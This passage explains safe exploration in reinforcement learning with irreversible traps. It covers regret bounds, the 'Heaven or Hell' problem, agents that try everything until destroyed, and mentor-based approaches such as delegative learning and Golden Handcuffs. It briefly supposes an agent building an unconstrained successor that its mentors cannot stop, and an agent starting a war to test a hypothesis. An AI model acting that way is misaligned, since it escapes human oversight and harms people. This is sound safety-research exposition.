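Thompson sampling does explore enough. Here the agent draws a whole environment instead of a payout rate for each button, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before drawing again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in eleven is an environment other than the punishing one, so sooner or later the agent presses another button. If no punishment follows, that rules out the punishing environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends this kind of added exploration to alleviate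 AIXI's problem.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that in any countable class of environments, including random ones, a Thompson sampling agent's expected shortfall from optimal behavior approaches zero. This is consistent with the impossibility of strong optimality, because that proof concerns deterministic policies. An agent that chooses partly at random can keep exploring forever while the probability that it explores at any given step shrinks to zero.

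Low regret requires more, because regret also counts what the agent lost before it learned. The same paper proves that regret grows more slowly than T, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes and its discounting meets some mild conditions. If the agent is in the punishing environment, it loses every later reward once a draw leads it to press another button. From then on its shortfall is zero, because no policy could do any better.

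## Exploration that cannot be undone

Suppose a panel has two buttons, and the first press permanently determines whether it pays. Panel X pays a coin at every step from then on if the agent presses button 1 first, and never pays if the agent presses button 2 first. On panel Y, the buttons have the opposite effects. The agent knows that it has one of these two panels, but not which.

Let p be the probability that the agent presses button 1 first. It has seen nothing yet, so p is the same on both panels. The best policy for either panel earns T coins in T steps. The agent loses all of them with probability 1 − p on panel X and with probability p on panel Y, so the two regrets add up to

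(1 − p)T + pT = T

The regret on at least one panel is therefore T/2 or more, so no policy has low regret on both. An agent that picks a button at random loses half the attainable reward on average on either panel. An agent that always presses button 1 gets all the attainable reward on X but none on Y.

In an ordinary bandit, a wrong first press loses little reward and gives the agent useful evidence. Here, the agent learns exactly which panel it has from a single press, but it can't use that knowledge because no later press changes anything. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that low regret can be impossible even with only two candidate environments. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

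The result depends on what counts as the agent's ignorance. If the good button is instead determined by a fair coin toss inside the panel after the first press, the agent's chance of success is the same as before. But even a policy designed for this panel now succeeds only half the time, so every policy has zero regret.

### How ordinary regret bounds exclude traps

Many regret bounds assume that the environment resets. If the panel went back to its starting state every 20 steps, a wrong first press would cost the agent 20 coins. The agent could then press the right button in every later episode.

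Other bounds assume that the agent can get back from every state. The bound for UCRL2, for example, is proportional to the diameter. The diameter of panel X is infinite because no route leads from the state that never gives a reward to the one that always does, so the bound guarantees nothing there.

Asymptotic optimality excludes the problem less obviously, by comparing the agent only with policies that start from the situation it is already in. After a wrong first press, every policy earns nothing, so the agent's shortfall is zero. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in Hell counts as a success by this standard.

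Methods that work well under these assumptions can be disastrous without them. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose one of ten buttons destroys the agent. UCB starts by trying each button once, so it presses that button within its first ten steps. An ε-greedy agent that acts at random with probability t^(−1/3) at step t has only about a 4% chance of surviving 100 steps, even if it presses the deadly button only when acting at random.

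### Why trying everything leads to destruction

Asymptotic optimality ignores past losses, so one might hope that an agent could achieve it while staying out of traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this is generally impossible. Their argument has three premises:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute.
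2. The true environment contains no heaven. With rewards between 0 and 1, this means that the agent's expected discounted average reward stays some distance below 1 in the long run.
3. The agent keeps returning to situations in which some plan of k steps would destroy it with probability at least ε. A program must be able to recognise these situations and carry out the plan.

The first two premises imply that the agent tries everything. Suppose button 1 pays half a coin, while button 2 pays nothing and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent. Suppose also that the agent presses button 2 n − 1 times and then never again. A second panel could behave the same way until the nth press of button 2, then pay a whole coin at every step. The agent would never discover the difference, as in the proof that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal. On the second panel, it would keep earning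 half a coin per step when one more press of button 2 would raise that to a whole coin, which contradicts the first premise.

The proof extends this reasoning to longer plans by induction. If the agent starts a two-step plan infinitely often but completes it only finitely often, it keeps stopping one step short of a possible heaven. It must therefore complete the plan infinitely often too.

By the third premise, each attempt at the deadly plan has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent. The probability of surviving n separate attempts is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. In the example, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 presses of button 2.

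So, with probability 1, either something destroys the agent or the third premise eventually fails. If the premise fails, the agent no longer meets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to become unable to destroy itself even on purpose. The term does not fit a chess program, which never had that ability.

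The theorem holds for any event, so it needs no exact definition of destruction. A slightly weaker version covers weakly optimal agents, for which the opportunities must make up a lasting share of all steps. Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including the one based on Thompson sampling, try everything even when a heaven is within reach.

However, the theorem sets no upper limit on how long the agent survives. If only one particular sequence of 29 presses is deadly, an agent that explores in increasingly rare bursts may survive for an extremely long time.

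### Whether the premises are reasonable

The first premise is the most questionable, because it requires the agent to do well in every environment in a very wide class. A panel that turns into heaven on the 5,000th press of a dangerous button seems contrived. Cohen and colleagues defend the wide class by arguing that the real world isn't a small set of fully visible states. They want results about advanced agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance.

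A much smaller class can cause the same problem, though. The example needs only the plain panel and, for each n, one rival where heaven begins at the nth press. The problem arises because n has no upper limit. If the agent knew that heaven would begin by the tenth press or not at all, it could find out which by pressing ten times, with a 99% chance of surviving. If the limit were 1,000 presses, its chance would be 37%. Narrowing the class helps if it limits how long the agent has to keep testing.

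Asymptotic optimality is itself harder to defend as a requirement, because it gives the same weight to every environment, however improbable. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether jumping from high enough would let it fly. Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered about this as a child. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

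A Bayesian agent can stop testing. In one of the paper's examples, button 1 always pays half a coin. Button 2 either never pays or pays a whole coin at every press from some unknown step onwards. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and assigns a probability of 1/2 to button 2 never paying and 1/4 to it paying from the start. Trying button 2 once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59 coins per step, compared with 0.5 for staying on button 1. But if the agent tries button 2 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46 coins per step, so the agent stays on button 1.

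Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour, which AIXI shares, reasonable given their theorem. That seems right for any agent that can be permanently harmed. But a Bayesian agent isn't necessarily safe. If its prior gives enough weight to a heaven behind a deadly button, its optimal choice is to press the button.

### Traps that an agent can study safely

A prior is learnable if the average regret of some family of policies approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient. The prior over panels X and Y is not learnable, and neither are most priors that include traps. Some priors with traps are learnable, however, because the agent can study the trap before it has to risk anything.

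Suppose the two-button panel has a third button that earns nothing but is known to be safe. It lights the lamp 60% of the time on panel X and 40% of the time on panel Y. The agent presses it until either lamp-on or lamp-off results lead by 23, then presses the button the evidence favours. This takes about 115 presses on average, and the chance of a fatal mistake is about 1 in 11,000. Over 10,000 steps, the agent's regret is about 116 coins, compared with 5,000 without the third button. The number of presses needed grows only with ln T, so the average regret approaches zero.

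A more general method assumes that each candidate environment comes with a list of safe actions, including a long-run best action for every state. The agent takes only actions that are safe in all the candidates it still considers possible. The results may rule out some candidates, which can make further actions safe by the same test. Eventually the agent either finds enough safe actions to act optimally or reaches a point where no action is certainly safe. A program can efficiently check in advance which will happen. For priors without such lists, even deciding whether they are learnable is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponentially long on some cases.

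If a prior isn't learnable, the agent can still aim for Bayes-optimality, which remains well defined. If panels X and Y are equally probable, either first press is Bayes-optimal. But finding a Bayes-optimal policy, or even a close approximation, is also NP-hard as the numbers of states and candidates grow. Without traps, Thompson sampling over whole environments often provides a good approximation with a manageable amount of computation. With traps, it can fail badly because it acts on each hypothesis in proportion to its probability, regardless of how much damage that would do if the hypothesis were false.

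### Whether people avoid traps by learning or by thinking

People face traps, and researchers disagree about how they have survived. One view is that humanity can recover from most mistakes. A single person or small group would struggle to lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual course at once. On this view, human history resembles learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. Evolution has also produced new variants for billions of years, and none has wiped out all life.

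The opposing view is that people avoid the worst traps by thinking. No one could have discovered by trial and error within one lifetime that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer, and no one can start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Evolution's record isn't reassuring either, since most species have gone extinct. On this view, designers should look for a good prior and let the agent reason from it, rather than expect good decisions about such risks from an algorithm with guarantees for a whole class of environments.

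Defenders of the first view reply that governments acted on CFCs only after some damage was apparent. They also argue that "learning" only means the environment is unknown at first, so a learning agent needn't try what its beliefs already rule out. But beliefs seldom rule things out completely. If a Thompson sampling agent assigned a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would do good, it would start a war in about 5% of its learning periods.

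The disagreement is partly about words, since reasoning needs premises and people got many of theirs from experience. Chemists could study how CFCs break down in a laboratory, where a mistake did little harm. This worked because the same physical laws hold in the laboratory and the upper atmosphere, and because most local actions have mainly local effects. The critics still seem right about risks that can't be tested on a small scale, where the agent has to rely on its prior or on someone who knows better.

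### Delegating to an advisor

In a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen advises against letting an agent explore at all: "Have a person or some trusted entity do it for you." Cohen's paper with Catt and Hutter describes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act. It does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

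Kosoy gave a version with a regret bound. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing the environment and how an advisor would act in it. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and sees which action the advisor takes.

The algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each, the agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If so, the action might be a trap, and the agent delegates to the advisor instead. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise a very unlikely hypothesis could make it delegate forever.

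On the two-button panel, the agent has two hypotheses. Either it has panel X and the advisor would press button 1, or it has panel Y and the advisor would press button 2. Either button could be one the advisor would never press, so the agent delegates. If the advisor presses button 1, that single delegation lets the agent rule out panel Y, which it could not have done by exploring on its own.

The advisor doesn't have to be very good. It must never take an action that reduces what is achievable in the long run, and in every state its probability of taking a long-run best action must exceed some small minimum. On an ordinary ten-button panel, where every press is harmless, an advisor that presses at random meets both conditions. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have regret proportional to T, but an agent that learns from the results can do much better.

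If the agent looks about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, its regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). These rates depend on the interval length and the threshold for discarding hypotheses. Longer intervals reduce the loss from switching between plans but delay learning. A lower threshold makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis but requires more delegation.

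The remaining factors in the bound are large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, an advisor that picks a best action at least a tenth of the time, and recoverable mistakes that lose about ten coins each, the bound guarantees nothing until H reaches about 500 million steps, even if its unspecified constant is 1. The theorem also requires finite numbers of states and hypotheses, and the agent's hypotheses must include the correct one about its advisor.

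### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A robot surgeon may never see exactly the same situation twice, so it can't learn separately what to do in each one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) studied how an agent with limited access to a mentor can keep its overall chance of catastrophe low. Plaut and colleagues later extended this work to earning high reward in environments with infinitely many states, no resets and some mistakes that can't be undone.

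Each situation is described by n numbers, and advice is assumed to carry over to similar situations. If the mentor recommends an action for one situation, taking that action in another raises the risk by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should still be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent doesn't need to know the constant, but it must be able to tell how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

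The agent predicts what the mentor would do, and does it if the mentor has already taken that action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions. For a run of T steps, "sufficiently similar" means within a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)), and the agent asks at random on a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of all steps.

With n = 1 and 10,000 steps, the agent asks the mentor at random on one step in ten, and the distance limit is 0.01. Because it gets feedback on only a tenth of its predictions, it makes about ten times as many mistakes as it would with feedback on all of them. But it acts on a mistaken prediction only if the mentor has taken the same action in a situation at most 0.01 away, so each mistake adds little risk. The total added risk is ten times 0.01, or 0.1, multiplied by factors that depend on the problem. Over a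 million steps, the 0.1 falls to 0.03. The total added risk, not just the risk per step, therefore approaches zero as the planned run gets longer.

The agent needs no rewards for this, so the same guarantee holds for every way of assigning risks that fits the assumptions. Plaut and colleagues use this generality to derive a guarantee about reward from the one about catastrophe. The agent's regret relative to the mentor is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The agent and the mentor start in the same state and each follows its own path, so the regret includes any reward the agent loses by falling into a trap, even if it acts as well as possible afterwards.

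The number of dimensions determines how soon the agent can work alone. The table shows the share of steps on which it asks at random.

| Numbers describing a situation | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% |

A real situation would usually take far more than ten numbers to describe, so the guarantee has little practical use without a very compact description. The mentor must also answer every question, follow a fixed rule that is simple enough to learn, and give advice that carries over to similar cases. The guarantee still holds if the mentor is far from optimal, but it is correspondingly weak. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one only learns to predict its mentor, so it cannot find out that another action would be better.

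### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) combine a mentor with a prior that makes AIXI avoid new kinds of events. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for a large number L. Once the agent has received good rewards for a long time, it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose.

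Suppose L is 1,999 and the agent assigns probability p to getting the lowest reward forever from now on. Its expected discounted average reward is then at most 1 − 2,000p, which falls to −1 if p reaches 1 in 1,000. Whenever this expected reward is −1 or lower, a mentor takes over for that step.

A universal prior always assigns some probability to worlds that behave normally until a certain event and then give a reward of −L forever. Experience can't rule out these worlds before the event first happens. The possibility of such a hell keeps the agent from trying anything new on its own, whereas in the theorem about asymptotic optimality, the possibility that a panel would turn into heaven forced the agent to try everything.

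Simple events are the easiest to guard against, because worlds with short descriptions get higher probabilities. If a program of ℓ bits can recognise an event and L is at least 2^(ℓ+C), where C is a constant, the agent's own planning never triggers the event before a mentor has. For a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe, L would have to be more than 10³⁰ even if C were zero. A larger L makes the agent more cautious but weakens its performance guarantee.

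The agent still has to learn what its mentors can do, so at step t, if no mentor is in control, it picks one at random with probability t^(−1/3) and follows it for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of steps that mentors control approaches zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, it is about 93% around step 1,000, 70% around step 1,000,000 and 26% around step one billion.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret compared with its best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε) for any ε above zero. More exactly, on all but about T^(2/3+ε) of the first T steps, the agent's expected future reward is at most slightly below that of any mentor it consults often enough. This compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation, not one who was in charge from the start. As with asymptotic optimality, the agent could therefore meet this standard inside a trap. Only the separate safety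 result rules that out, and only if the mentors avoid the trap too.

The mentors must therefore never be the first to cause a catastrophe, even when they take over in a situation that the agent created. They need to know a safe action, but they don't have to recognise every dangerous one. At least one mentor must also perform well for the regret guarantee to be of much use.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limitations of their agent. No program can run it exactly, because its prior covers every computable environment. The agent treats good and bad surprises alike, so its caution may keep it from achieving things that none of its mentors can. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop that successor.
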